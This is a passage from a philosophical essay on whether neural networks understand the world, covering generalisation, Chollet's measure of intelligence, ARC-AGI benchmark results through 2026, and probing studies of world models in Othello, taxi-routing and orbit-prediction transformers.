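The argument also treats understanding as a single scale. Baumberger proposes three: how well someone can use a theory, how well the theory fits the facts, and how well justified they are in relying on it. One person can be ahead of another on one scale and behind on a different one. In the sixteenth century, an astronomer who followed Ptolemy and put the earth at the centre could predict the planets' positions better than a contemporary who followed Copernicus, though the Copernican was right that the planets orbit the sun. Philosophers still disagree about which of them understood the planets better. Some comparisons across scales don't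 make sense, as in Kennedy and McNally's example of saying that a man is as wide as he is punctual.

So it may be a mistake to ask how close a network is to human understanding, as if there were only one scale. A model could use more theories than any physicist and have weaker grounds for relying on them. But this wouldn't establish a difference in kind. If one man is taller and another is heavier, they still differ only in degree on each scale. They would differ in kind only if one of them were at zero on at least one scale.

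Better understanding can also involve a new ability. Baumberger discusses a proposal by Grimm on which young children and higher animals have a minimal understanding, because they reliably grasp what depends on what. Reflective understanding adds the ability to put those dependencies into words. Saying that a person understands more than an ape might therefore make the difference sound like one of degree, even though the person has an ability that the ape lacks completely.

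Baumberger thinks that context determines how much understanding someone needs before we say outright that she understands. A teenager may understand climate change by the standards of a school exam but not by those of a research institute. So if a physicist understands a problem and a network doesn't, we can't safely infer that they differ in kind, because they may differ only in degree.

### Where a difference in kind could lie

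Ability-based accounts of understanding make it hard to argue that networks differ from people in kind, because later networks might acquire any ability that today's lack. On such accounts, a network that performed as people do in every possible case would understand just as they do. The cognitive scientist Sean Trott calls this way of thinking the "duck test" in *How could we know if Large Language Models understand language?*, and on the whole he favours it. He concedes that it is hard to say how many tests a system must pass, and that a test may not measure what its designers think it does.

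Model-based accounts allow more easily for a difference in kind, because two systems can give the same answers when only one of them has the relevant structure inside. LOOK-UP and EQUATION differ in this way. This supports the sceptic only if networks resemble LOOK-UP, which has to be tested by experiment. The result may vary from task to task, since a network could compute some answers from a principle and retrieve others from memory, as people do when they recite the multiplication table.

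If understanding requires a certain history, a difference in kind is easy to state, perhaps too easy. Chen and colleagues imagine an AI therapist that has learned about a patient called Alex, but would be in exactly the same internal state if it had talked instead with a different Alex, whom it has never met. If we say that it understands only the Alex it met, the difference lies entirely in its past, not in its workings or behaviour. Economos's objection about location applies here, because we need a reason to think that this fact about the past bears on grasping how things are connected. Contact also comes in degrees. A system trained on descriptions and pictures of strawberries has more contact with them than one trained on descriptions alone, but even the second has some, because people who had eaten strawberries wrote some of those descriptions.

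A requirement about conscious experience leaves the most room, at least if networks have no experience at all. You may know that the Sun is 1,300,000 times the size of the Earth and still learn something from seeing a bowling ball next to a peppercorn. Some philosophers would say that you now understand the fact more deeply, or in a way that nothing without consciousness could. But experience may only be a means to understanding. Chen and colleagues suggest that falling in love might be the only way to form an accurate model of love, and that the understanding would then consist in the model. If so, a network that somehow formed the same model without the experience would understand love as well as anyone. (A later section takes up the arguments about experience and contact with the world.)

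Some people rule out in advance that networks understand language, on the grounds that they lack something understanding requires. Trott calls this "axiomatic rejection". He points out that if networks can't understand language by definition, then any comprehension test a network passes must be a bad test, including tests we use on people. One can avoid this consequence by holding that understanding requires something and leaving open whether networks have it. But then one has to say what evidence would show that a network had it, and Trott complains that John Searle never does so in his well-known Chinese Room argument.

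## Generalisation: how far beyond its examples a learner can go

Success on new cases is the most obvious evidence of understanding, but neural networks handle some kinds of new cases much better than others.

Suppose a network has learned a function *f* from *n* examples, each an input *xᵢ* with its correct answer *yᵢ*. Its training error is the average loss on those examples:

training error = (1/*n*) Σ *L*(*f*(*xᵢ*), *yᵢ*)

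How well it generalises depends on a different quantity, the expected error on a case drawn from some source *P*:

*R*(*f*) = E[*L*(*f*(*x*), *y*)], with (*x*, *y*) drawn from *P*

E is the average over all the cases *P* can produce, weighted by how likely each one is. Researchers estimate this average from held-out examples.

The error *R* depends heavily on the distribution *P* from which cases are drawn. A network with a tiny *R* on the distribution that supplied its training examples may have a large *R* on cases from outside it. A new type of task is harder still, because the learner has never met the rule and has to work it out from a handful of examples. Measuring how well a learner does this requires averaging over tasks as well as over cases.

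### Chollet's ladder

The AI researcher François Chollet arranged these abilities in order in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019):

- A program that plays noughts and crosses by checking every possible game doesn't generalise at all, because no position is new to it.
- Local generalisation means handling new cases of a familiar task, as when a network tells cats from dogs in photographs it hasn't seen.
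- Broad generalisation covers a whole area of activity, including situations that the system's makers didn't foresee. A robot that could walk into any kitchen and make coffee would have it.
- Extreme generalisation means handling entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with anything met before. In 2019, Chollet thought only people and possibly some other animals could do this.

He also distinguished situations that are new only to the system from those that are new to its developers too. If a developer foresees a situation and builds in the right response, the developer has done the generalising, so the second kind is the stricter test. People pass an equivalent test, since we handle things that none of our ancestors met during our evolution.

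Chollet defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skill. Leaving out most of his notation, a system's intelligence is the average, over a range of tasks, of something like this:

skill reached × difficulty of generalising ÷ (priors + experience)

Priors are what a learner knows before it starts. If two learners with the same priors become equally good at chess, one after a hundred games and the other after ten million, the first is more intelligent. Skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence, because a developer with unlimited data can train a system to any level of skill.

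*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary in dialogue form, doubts that efficient learning is all we mean by intelligence, though it accepts that it is a sign of intelligence. Understanding is even less closely tied to efficiency, since a slow student can end up understanding a proof completely. Efficiency is also a matter of degree, so a learner that needs a million times more practice than a person differs in kind only if there is something it can't learn at all.

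### The argument from interpolation

One argument says that there is. To interpolate is to estimate a value between known ones, as when someone guesses the temperature at noon from the readings at eleven and one. To extrapolate is to go beyond them. The argument runs:

1. Networks handle new cases only by interpolating between their examples.
2. People can also extrapolate.
3. No amount of interpolation adds up to extrapolation.
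4. So people have an ability that networks lack altogether, and more examples won't supply it.

To reach a conclusion about understanding, it also needs the premise that people extrapolate because they grasp the rule behind the examples.

A sine wave shows why people find this convincing. If you train a small network with one input on values of sin(*x*) for *x* between 0 and 4π (about 12.57), which is two full waves, it will be accurate within that range, even for values of *x* that were not in the training data. At *x* = 20, where the right answer is 0.91, it will almost certainly be wrong.

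The reason is the function each unit computes. A common choice is max(0, *wx* + *b*), where *b* is another adjustable number. Its graph is straight except for one kink at *x* = −*b*/*w*. The sum of many such units is a line with many kinks, which can follow a wave closely. But there are finitely many kinks, and the line is straight after the last one. Training does not favour placing kinks where there are no examples.

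A person who sees two full waves can notice that the pattern repeats every 2π. To find the value at 20, she subtracts 4π to get 7.43 and reads the answer from the part she has seen. This is also a problem for premise 3, because the subtraction turns extrapolation into interpolation. Although 20 is far outside the examples on the number line, its position in the cycle is among those she has seen.

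Liu Ziyin and colleagues used this in 2020 by giving the units a function with a repeating part, *x* + sin²(*x*), and the networks could then continue periodic patterns. So the failure comes from an assumption built into the units, not from learning by adjusting weights. The sceptic can reply that the researchers noticed the repetition for the network, whereas the person noticed it herself. This objection is fair for the small network but weaker for language models like those that solved the physics problems, which can recognise a sine wave in a list of numbers and write down the formula. These models met many sine waves in training, but people who recognise one quickly have also seen many before.

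### Inside and outside in many dimensions

With one input, "between the examples" just means within an interval. With more inputs, the usual definition relies on the convex hull, which in two dimensions is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. In general, a new case *x* lies inside the hull if it is a weighted average of the examples:

*x* = *λ*₁*x*₁ + *λ*₂*x*₂ + … + *λₙxₙ*, where no *λ* is negative and they add up to 1

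Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argued that when data have more than about 100 dimensions, a new case almost never lies inside the convex hull of the training examples, the smallest convex region that contains them all. Even a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 dimensions. For points spread evenly through a ball in *d* dimensions, a theorem from 1988 implies that a new point will almost certainly fall outside the hull with fewer than roughly 2^(*d*/2)/*d* examples, which is about 11 trillion for 100 dimensions.

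A network turns an image's raw pixels into a shorter list of features before classifying the image, so it may be better to test for extrapolation in those features. *Over-parameterization* (2022) found that classifying images requires considerable extrapolation even with only 64 features. On this definition, premise 1 is false, because networks extrapolate whenever they recognise a new photograph of a cat.

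This doesn't show that networks can do what the person did with the sine wave. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) points out that once the dimensions outnumber the examples, checking whether a case lies in the hull becomes useless, because nearly every case lies outside. Balestriero and colleagues likewise concluded that the usual definition is a doubtful indicator of how well a system generalises. A defender of the original argument can therefore restate it as the claim that networks do well on cases that resemble their examples in the relevant respects and badly on cases that don't. This seems much closer to the truth, but resemblance comes in degrees, so the restated argument gives less support to a difference in kind.

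### How people go beyond their examples

The second premise also needs qualifying. Uri Hasson, Samuel Nastase and Ariel Goldstein argued in *Direct Fit to Nature* (2020) that brains may work much as large networks do. A brain has an enormous number of adjustable connections and receives a dense stream of experience, so it can fit that experience directly, without extracting simple rules from it. A child sees faces from so many angles and in so many kinds of light that a new view is usually close to a familiar one. Interpolating between familiar views therefore works for almost any view the child is likely to see. They compare this with evolution, which produces well-adapted organisms without representing any principles of design.

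The direct-fit proposal is a plausible account of how people recognise faces or catch balls, but it is less clear how it would explain Newton's step from falling objects to the orbit of the Moon. Hasson and colleagues accept that people also reason deliberately, and suggest that this reasoning rests on direct fit. If so, people and networks could differ in deliberate reasoning even if they learn in the same way.

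Experiments on function learning show that people often extrapolate badly. In a 1997 study by Edward DeLosh, Jerome Busemeyer and Mark McDaniel, participants learned from examples how one quantity depended on another, then predicted values outside the range they had practised on. They learned curves well within that range, but beyond it their predictions tended to follow straight lines and drift away from the true curve, much as the small network's do after its last kink.

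People extrapolate better when they see the data as a graph. Eric Schulz and colleagues found in 2017 that people favour continuations built from simple parts, such as a steady trend plus a repeating wave. So they can extrapolate, but it depends on whether they recognise the pattern. The argument from interpolation can't settle whether networks lack this ability or have less of it, so that has to be tested by experiment.

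### How much experience each needs

The organisers of the BabyLM Challenge, a contest for training language models on little text, estimate that a child hears fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. Meta trained its Llama 3 models, released in 2024, on over 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words, which is about 110,000 times as many.

There are several reasons not to take that ratio at face value. Children also see. LeCun has estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and that the optic nerves carry about two megabytes a second:

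16,000 × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes ≈ 10¹⁴ bytes

A child takes in at least as much visual data as the text used to train Llama 3 contains, but much of that data is repetitive, and blind children learn to speak without it.

Llama 3 also learned far more facts than any child, so a better comparison is how much text a network and a child each need to learn the same ability. In the first BabyLM contest in 2023, the winning entries used no more than 100 million words and outscored models trained on trillions, mainly on tests of grammar and simple comprehension. The entries went through the same text many times, but the result still suggests that much of the difference in word count between large models and children comes from the other things large models learn.

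Chollet's formula divides by priors as well as experience, and newborns inherit some priors from evolution. But they can't inherit very much. The human genome holds at most about 750 megabytes, and *On the Measure of Intelligence* argues that evolution passes information into genes too slowly for people to be born with vast amounts of specifically human knowledge.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, said in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", and called this obvious. He imagined two students of competitive programming, one who practises for 10,000 hours and becomes the best, and another who practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks models resemble the first. He allowed that evolution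 might explain why people learn to see and move so quickly, but thought mathematics and programming were too recent for it to explain why people learn those quickly too. He suspected that people simply have a better way of learning. Chollet (2025) similarly complained in *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* that training on ever more text had stopped improving true generalisation.

One response is that mathematics may draw on much older abilities, such as a sense of number and space. Another is that Sutskever compared the wrong stages. If training a network corresponds to evolution and childhood together, adult learning corresponds to what a trained model picks up from a few examples in its instructions, without any change to its weights. On that comparison, models are much more efficient. But if training counts as evolution, it can't also count as study, and people who never studied physics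 don't know its literature. Sutskever's view fits a difference in degree reasonably well, because he sees human learning as proof that a better method exists and hopes to give it to machines.

### The ARC-AGI tests

Chollet designed a test to measure the efficiency he had defined. It requires only the basic knowledge people seem to be born with about objects, small numbers, simple geometry and things that pursue goals. The test, now called ARC-AGI (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence), has had three versions.

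**ARC-AGI-1**, released in 2019, is a set of puzzles that each show a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Each puzzle has a different rule, which might be to remove everything except the largest shape. *H-ARC* (LeGris and Vong, 2024) tested 1,729 people, who got 64.2% right on average on the public evaluation set.

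The best program in the 2020 competition scored about 20%. Over the next few years language models grew more than 10,000-fold, but according to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) the best scores had reached only about 34% by early 2024. Progress came from letting systems adapt to each puzzle, either by training briefly on its examples or by reasoning at length before answering. OpenAI's o3, which used the second method, scored 75.7% in December 2024.

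The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, concludes in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that language models without such adaptation can only retrieve and interpolate patterns from their training, and that reasoning gave them "non-zero fluid intelligence". If so, a difference in kind once existed but disappeared when developers trained networks to reason and gave them time to do it. That would make the difference superficial in Adler's sense.

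**ARC-AGI-2**, released in March 2025, has the same format as the first version but combines several rules in one puzzle. People take about five minutes per puzzle, compared with 30 seconds on the first version. ARC Prize (2025) reported that at least two people had solved each puzzle within two attempts. The winning competition entry scored 24% in 2025 and 91.25% in 2026 (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026). By July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had passed 90% on both of the first two versions at a negligible cost per puzzle (Alberto, *OpenAI GPT-5.6*).

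Some of this progress may come from practice. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model used ARC's code for the colours (3 for green, 6 for magenta), although its instructions didn't mention it. The foundation believes that leading models have trained on many similar puzzles. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) reports that a tiny network trained from scratch only on ARC puzzles solved about 76% of ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation set, more than the average person, but only 17% of ARC-AGI-2. This supports the worry in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) that the tests may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle.

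**ARC-AGI-3**, from March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small games on a grid. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. If the human baseline for a level is *h* actions and the machine takes *a*, its score for the level is (*h*/*a*)², up to a cap, so a machine that needs twice as many actions gets 25%. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept only the games that at least two of them finished. Its statement that people solve 100% of the games therefore means that some people solved each game, not that a typical person solves them all.

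At launch, no leading model reached 1%. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes the foundation's analysis of 160 attempts from that spring. Models often noticed what a single action did but failed to combine such observations to work out how the whole game worked. They also mistook new games for old ones. GPT-5.5 mistook a game about combinations of keys for Breakout, in which a paddle bounces a ball at bricks. This looks very much like a system falling back on the examples most similar to the new game.

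By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 when it kept only the notes it chose to carry forward, and 99.9% when its earlier reasoning also carried over from move to move, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and wrote down the rules of unfamiliar games in a compact notation of its own. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, objects to the common comparison between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because Sol's score came from the notes-only setup. Sol had scored 38.3% in OpenAI's own test with its reasoning retained, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. The setup that retains reasoning seems the fairer comparison with people, who don't forget their reasoning after every move.

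| Version | Typical human result | Early machine score | Machine scores by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% average on the public evaluation set | about 20% (2020) | over 90% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | at least two people solved each puzzle | 24% (2025 competition) | over 90% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | at least two of ten people finished each game | 0.5% (March 2026) | Claude Fable 5.2: 81.2% with notes only; GPT-6.2 Astra: 70.3% with notes only, 100% with reasoning retained |

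The December scores in the last row come from Faisal. Costs have improved less than scores. The September run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, and most of the games take a person only a few minutes. The scoring counts actions in the game but ignores computation and what the model learned beforehand. By Chollet's full definition, which includes experience, a model that uses as few actions as people do could still be far less efficient.

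### A shrinking gap or a recurring one

Machines took about five years to pass the average person on the first version, at most 16 months to pass 90% on the second, and under six months to reach 99.9% on the third. The gap seems to be closing faster and faster.

But each new version has reopened the gap. Models that did well on the first version initially scored below 10% on the second, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the third when it was already above 90% on the first two. A sceptic can argue that developers keep extending the range of tasks networks can do, but that only people can cope with a truly new task.

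The trouble with this reading is that the designers look for tasks that people find easy and machines find hard. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper calls the gap "definitionally a moving target". A student who is always tested on her weakest subject will keep getting poor results, however much she improves. So a low score at launch shows that such tasks still exist, but not that there are as many as before. How hard the designers have to look for them would be more informative. Their first version used puzzles that take 30 seconds, and the third required a studio to build whole games.

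A network has beaten the median person's efficiency on games it had never seen. This counts against one version of the difference in kind, that networks altogether lack the ability to work out an unfamiliar game without instructions. It is harder to tell whether they acquired a general ability or a large stock of tricks for games of this sort. *Continual-ARC* (2026) proposes a way to tell. A system works through a long stream of puzzles, and then the researchers freeze it and test it on fresh examples of those puzzles and on 100 puzzles that never appeared in the stream. A system that has only memorised should do well on the fresh examples and gain little on the new puzzles.

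The foundation plans a fourth version for early 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas. If untrained people solve these easily and the best models again score near zero at first, the case for a recurring gap will be stronger. If most people also fail, the test will no longer measure an ability that people in general have and networks lack.

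## World models: whether networks represent the world coherently

Someone who knows how a city's streets connect can find a way round a closed road, while someone who has only memorised routes may be stuck. Many researchers suspect that how well a network handles new cases similarly depends on whether it has a model of the world, so they have looked for such models inside networks.

### What counts as a world model

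People use "world model" for many things, including the small-scale models of reality that the psychologist Kenneth Craik thought we carry in our heads. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, proposed a precise definition, which they illustrate with a robot vacuum cleaner. A camera turns the state of the living room, *w*, into a picture, α(*w*). The first layers of a network, *f*, turn the picture into internal activity. Suppose that a simple function *g* reads the robot's position on a floor plan from that activity, and that φ gives the position directly from the room. The network contains a model of the position if

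*g*(*f*(α(*w*))) = φ(*w*) for every state *w*

In other words, reading the position off the network gives the same answer as looking at the room. The model is a simplified image of the process that generates the data, and it keeps that part of the process's structure. In practice the equation only has to hold approximately.

Almost any network would qualify without further conditions, because one could pick any *g* and call its output a model. Li and colleagues therefore require both *g* and φ to be simple. For example, *g* might be linear, meaning it only takes weighted sums of the network's activity.

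They also rule out models that are real but uninteresting. If the position is just as easy to read from the picture, the network hasn't had to learn it. This happens surprisingly often. For example, counts of which words occur near each other already contain a rough map of the world's geography. If the position is easy to read from the output, the task required the network to represent it. And if changing the representation doesn't change what the network does, the network may not be using it.

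Accuracy is not enough on this definition, since a look-up table for noughts and crosses could predict every position without containing a model of the game. But the definition is also fairly weak, because it only requires a network to represent the current state of the world, and not what would happen if something changed. (Later sections discuss a theorem that sufficiently capable agents must contain a world model, and the claim that even a perfect one would not amount to understanding.)

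### A network that learned Othello from lists of moves

The best-known test case is Othello-GPT, a small transformer that Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained for *Emergent World Representations* (2022). In Othello, players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board. Each disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the current colours of many discs, some of which may have changed several times.

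The network trained on 20 million games of random legal moves. It saw each game only as a list of squares and had to predict the next one. Nobody gave it the rules, or told it that there was a board or which squares were neighbours. On new games, its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To check whether it had memorised games, the researchers picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without any games that began with it. The error rate was still only 0.02%.

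They then used probes to look for a representation of the board inside the network. A probe is a small classifier trained to read some property from a network's activity, in this case whether a given square is black, white or empty. Linear probes got more than 20% of squares wrong. More powerful, non-linear probes got 1.7% wrong, compared with about 26% on an untrained network.

Linear probes had failed to recover the board, and a more powerful probe might compute the board itself rather than read it from the network. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) solved this problem in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* by changing the labels to "mine", "yours" and "empty". Othello-GPT predicts moves for black and white in turn, so it needs to track whether a disc belongs to the player about to move. With the new labels, linear probes classified up to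 99.6% of squares correctly. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) extended the experiment to seven language models and recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy.

Probes show that the information is there, but not that the network uses it. To test this, Li, Hopkins and colleagues edited the internal board. They might change square E6 from white to black in the network's activity while leaving the list of moves as it was. If the network uses the board, it should then predict the moves that are legal on the edited board. It nearly always did, averaging 0.12 errors per case over 1,000 cases, counting both illegal moves it predicted and legal ones it missed. If the edits had made no difference, the average would have been 2.68.

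The edits worked equally well on boards that no legal game could produce, with 0.06 errors per case. This is probably the best evidence against memorisation, because the network could not work out which moves are legal on an impossible board from stored games. Nanda and colleagues got similar results with a much simpler edit, which added the "mine", "yours" or "empty" direction to the network's activity. Othello-GPT seems to meet all the conditions in the 2025 definition.

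### A board made of local rules

How Othello-GPT works out the board is less clear. A person learns one rule about trapped lines and applies it everywhere. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report from 2024, describes many small rules tied to particular squares. One unit responds when a player has just moved to A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied. It then makes the model more likely to represent B4, C4 and D4 as "theirs" in its internal board. This rule doesn't carry over to other parts of the board, and it gives the wrong result when B4 or C4 is "mine", though later layers usually correct the mistake. Other units respond mainly to how many moves the players have made. The researchers' best guess was that the whole method consists of such heuristics, but they couldn't rule out a more compact algorithm alongside them.

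Nanda and colleagues also found that, from about the middle of the game, the network often computes the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where its representation of the board is complete. As the board fills up, simpler clues may be enough to tell which moves are legal. But editing the board representation still changed the predicted moves in these late positions, with 0.112 errors per case, so the network seems to use both the board representation and the simpler clues.

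This looks like a real difference from human players, though the network's design may account for much of it. A person can update a mental board after every move. Othello-GPT has eight layers and a game has up to 60 moves, so it can't do the same calculation one move at a time. One reader of the 2024 report argued that a large set of local rules may be close to the best solution available to such a network. In any case, the local rules are an account of how the network computes the board, and they don't show that it has no board. (The next section discusses mixtures of rules and shortcuts, including in arithmetic.)

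### A taxi network with an impossible map

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, tested for a world model through behaviour. They trained transformers on taxi directions in Manhattan, which had 4,580 intersections in their data. Each example gave a start, a destination and a list of turns such as "N, NW, E". One network learned from the shortest routes between real pick-up and drop-off points, a second from routes that allowed for simulated traffic, and a third from random walks.

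The networks seemed to have learned the city. They produced valid routes between new pairs of starting points and destinations 96% to 99% of the time. The network trained on shortest routes found the shortest one in 97% of cases.

The researchers then applied a test based on the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a result about formal languages. Suppose two taxis have taken different routes to the same intersection and are heading for the same destination. Any sequence of turns that is legal for one must be legal for the other. If *C*(*s*) is the set of continuations that a network accepts after route *s*, a coherent map requires that

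*C*(*s*₁) = *C*(*s*₂) whenever *s*₁ and *s*₂ lead to the same state

where a state is an intersection plus a destination. The researchers call this compression. They also test distinction, which requires a network to accept different continuations after routes that lead to different states.

A test that checks only the next move can miss serious failures. In a version of Connect 4 with columns 1,000 discs high, played until the board is full, a program that picks columns at random would choose a legal move in more than 99% of positions, even though it has no information about the board. Testing longer sequences of moves would reveal the failure, because the program doesn't track when a column is about to fill up.

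The researchers also ran the test on Othello-GPT and on a version trained on championship games. A perfect score is 1. The last column shows the share of truly distinguishing continuations that the network recognised.

| Network | Top prediction legal | Compression | Distinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi, shortest routes | nearly 100% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Taxi, simulated traffic | nearly 100% | 0.05 | 0.24 |
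| Taxi, random walks | nearly 100% | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Othello, championship games | about 95% | 0.00 | 0.27 |
| Othello, random games | 99.99% | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The compression test is strict. For each pair of routes, the researchers sampled 30 continuations from the network after one route. The pair failed if any step in any continuation had a probability below 1% after the other route. So a score of 0.10 doesn't mean that 90% of the network's turns were wrong.

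The researchers also drew the map implied by 6,400 routes from the random-walk network. Some streets labelled north-west ran east, and others could exist only as flyovers. When the researchers added random mistakes to correct routes at the network's error rate, the resulting map looked much more like Manhattan, so occasional mistakes alone don't explain the network's strange map.

The network trained on shortest routes also handled detours badly. It completed 99% of its journeys without detours, but only 6% when there was a 10% chance at each step that the researchers would replace its choice with the legal turn it ranked lowest. The network trained on random walks completed about half of its journeys even when that chance was 75%. Random routes and random games presumably help because they contain situations that sensible drivers and good players avoid.

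Vafa and colleagues found similar incoherence in language models. GPT-4 solved all of their fully specified puzzles about seating three people. But when two sets of clues allowed the same seating arrangements, it often accepted a further clue after one set and rejected it after the other (its compression score was 0.21). GPT-4 is now several generations old, so this result is weak evidence about current models.

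### Getting lost on a good map

The most important reply came two years later, when Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the random-walk network and found a mostly accurate map. For 99.6% of intersections, they could tell with at least 90% accuracy from the network's activity whether the taxi was there. They also changed the encoded position to an intersection next to the destination. For 99.3% of the intersections they could test, the network's next turn then led from there to the destination in at least one trial.

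The network also represents how streets connect, though less reliably. The researchers inserted the representation of an intersection into its activity, gave it a turn and recorded which intersection's representation became more active. The correct intersection ranked first for 77% of streets and in the top five for 93%. A separate "compass" encodes the direction of the destination. Without it, the network still makes legal turns but rarely reaches distant places.

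The network's routes implied an impossible map because its representations of intersections overlap. It represents more than 4,500 intersections in a space with a few hundred dimensions. The overlap normally doesn't matter, because the signal for the taxi's current position is strong enough. That signal weakens when the taxi has made at least 60 turns and is still at least 20 turns from its destination, which almost never happened in training. The representation of a wrong intersection can then become the most active, and the network may favor a turn that is legal there but illegal where the taxi actually is. In one common type of failure, removing the interference from overlapping representations cut the probability that the network gave to illegal turns by 80%.

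Beckmann and colleagues also examined 146 pairs of routes from the compression test. The network located the taxi correctly at the end of both routes in every pair, including the 94 that failed. It lost track of the taxi later, during the long continuation. On this account, the low score reflects trouble tracking the taxi's position rather than a bad map.

The reply is convincing for the random-walk network, but that network was the most coherent of the three, and the result may not hold for the one trained on shortest routes. Vafa and colleagues also obtained strange maps when they drew starts and destinations from the training distribution, so unusually long journeys may not fully explain them. The disagreement is partly about what "world model" means. The random-walk network has one if the term means a map that the network contains and uses, but not if it means accepting exactly the right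 continuations.

Other researchers tried to make the networks more coherent by changing how they are trained. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, trained a transformer to predict its own next internal state as well as the next token. This encourages it to summarise the past compactly instead of looking back through the whole list of turns. On tests that included world modelling, its representations were more compact than those of a transformer trained only on next-token prediction. In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026), training a network to predict several turns ahead raised its compression score on the taxi data.

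There is a theoretical reason why training should matter this much. Zhang, Chen and Chen (2025), in *When do Neural Networks Learn World Models?*, start from the fact that many different sets of hidden variables can fit the same data equally well, so the data alone can't force a network to find the right ones. They then assume that networks prefer simple solutions. For a single task, solving it directly is never more complicated than first recovering the hidden variables. With many tasks, one shared representation can simplify them all, and it is worth its cost once

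total simplification across tasks > *d*²

where *d* is the number of hidden yes-or-no variables. If the assumption is right, a network trained on one narrow task may have little reason to build a world model, while a language model, which has to predict text about almost everything, has much more.

### Planets without gravity

A network could track the world's state perfectly without learning the law that governs it. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) investigated this by simulating 10 million sequences of planetary positions and training a transformer to predict the next position. On new solar systems, its *R*² was above 0.9999, where 1 means perfect prediction.

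Newton's law says that the force between a planet and its sun is

*F* = *Gm*₁*m*₂/*r*²

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. The researchers reasoned that what a learner has already grasped should show in how it extends a few examples of something new. They gave the network a small number of correct forces and trained it to predict the rest. It did badly. They then trained it on forces from 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for a formula that matched its predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't even include the distance. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law every time.

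The network clearly hadn't learned anything that made Newtonian forces easy to pick up. The law of double cosines may not describe what it had learned instead, since a formula-finding program will return some formula for almost any set of poor predictions.

Vafa and colleagues ran a similar test on Othello networks and found that the networks made poor use of the board in new tasks. When a network had to report the whole board, its answer often had some discs wrong but still gave the right set of legal moves, so the network had kept what it needed for its original task. This is compatible with the success of the board edits, because those edits changed predictions in the original task.

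The obvious objection to the orbit study is that orbits can be predicted without knowing the forces involved. Johannes Kepler described planetary paths very accurately as ellipses decades before Newton explained them. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found that a transformer can do much the same. They first identified a flaw in the original design, which divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin an unrelated random code. The network had to learn which bins were close together, and it did so only roughly. Liu and colleagues entered the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added some noise during training so that small errors wouldn't build up.

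What the network learned then depended on how much of the past it could see. With 100 earlier positions, the researchers could read the dimensions of the ellipse from its activity almost perfectly (*R*² of about 0.998) and the forces less well (about 0.9). With only two positions, these results were reversed, and the *R*² for forces was about 0.999. Two positions are enough because Newtonian motion over a short time step Δ*t* follows roughly

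next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (Δ*t*)²

and the acceleration is proportional to the force. A network that can't see the rest of the orbit has to calculate something like the acceleration if it is to predict well.

This shows that a transformer can represent Newtonian forces, but only after the researchers decided that the distant past was irrelevant, which is a large part of what Newton discovered. Liu and colleagues also relied on probes, so we don't know whether their network would pass the original test of learning forces from a few examples. The network that fitted ellipses made better long-range predictions, so training that rewards only accurate prediction may not push a network from Kepler's ellipses to Newton's forces.

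### How coherent are people's models?

People can find their way around using mental maps that are geometrically impossible. In a 1983 study, Ian Moar and Gordon Bower asked residents of Cambridge, England, to estimate the angles at which familiar streets met. The estimates were biased towards right angles, so when three streets formed a triangle, its angles added up to much more than 180 degrees. In a 2017 study, William Warren and colleagues had people explore a virtual maze containing "wormholes" that moved and turned them as they walked through. People learned to get around the maze without noticing that its layout was impossible.

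People's everyday physics is inconsistent too. In experiments by Michael McCloskey and colleagues around 1980, many students thought a ball shot out of a curved tube would keep curving, when it actually goes straight. Mary Kaiser and colleagues later found that people do better when asked about water coming out of a curved hose. The same law governs both cases, but people seem to answer the familiar one from experience and the other from a mistaken theory. This is rather like a network whose predictions imply a different law for each sample.

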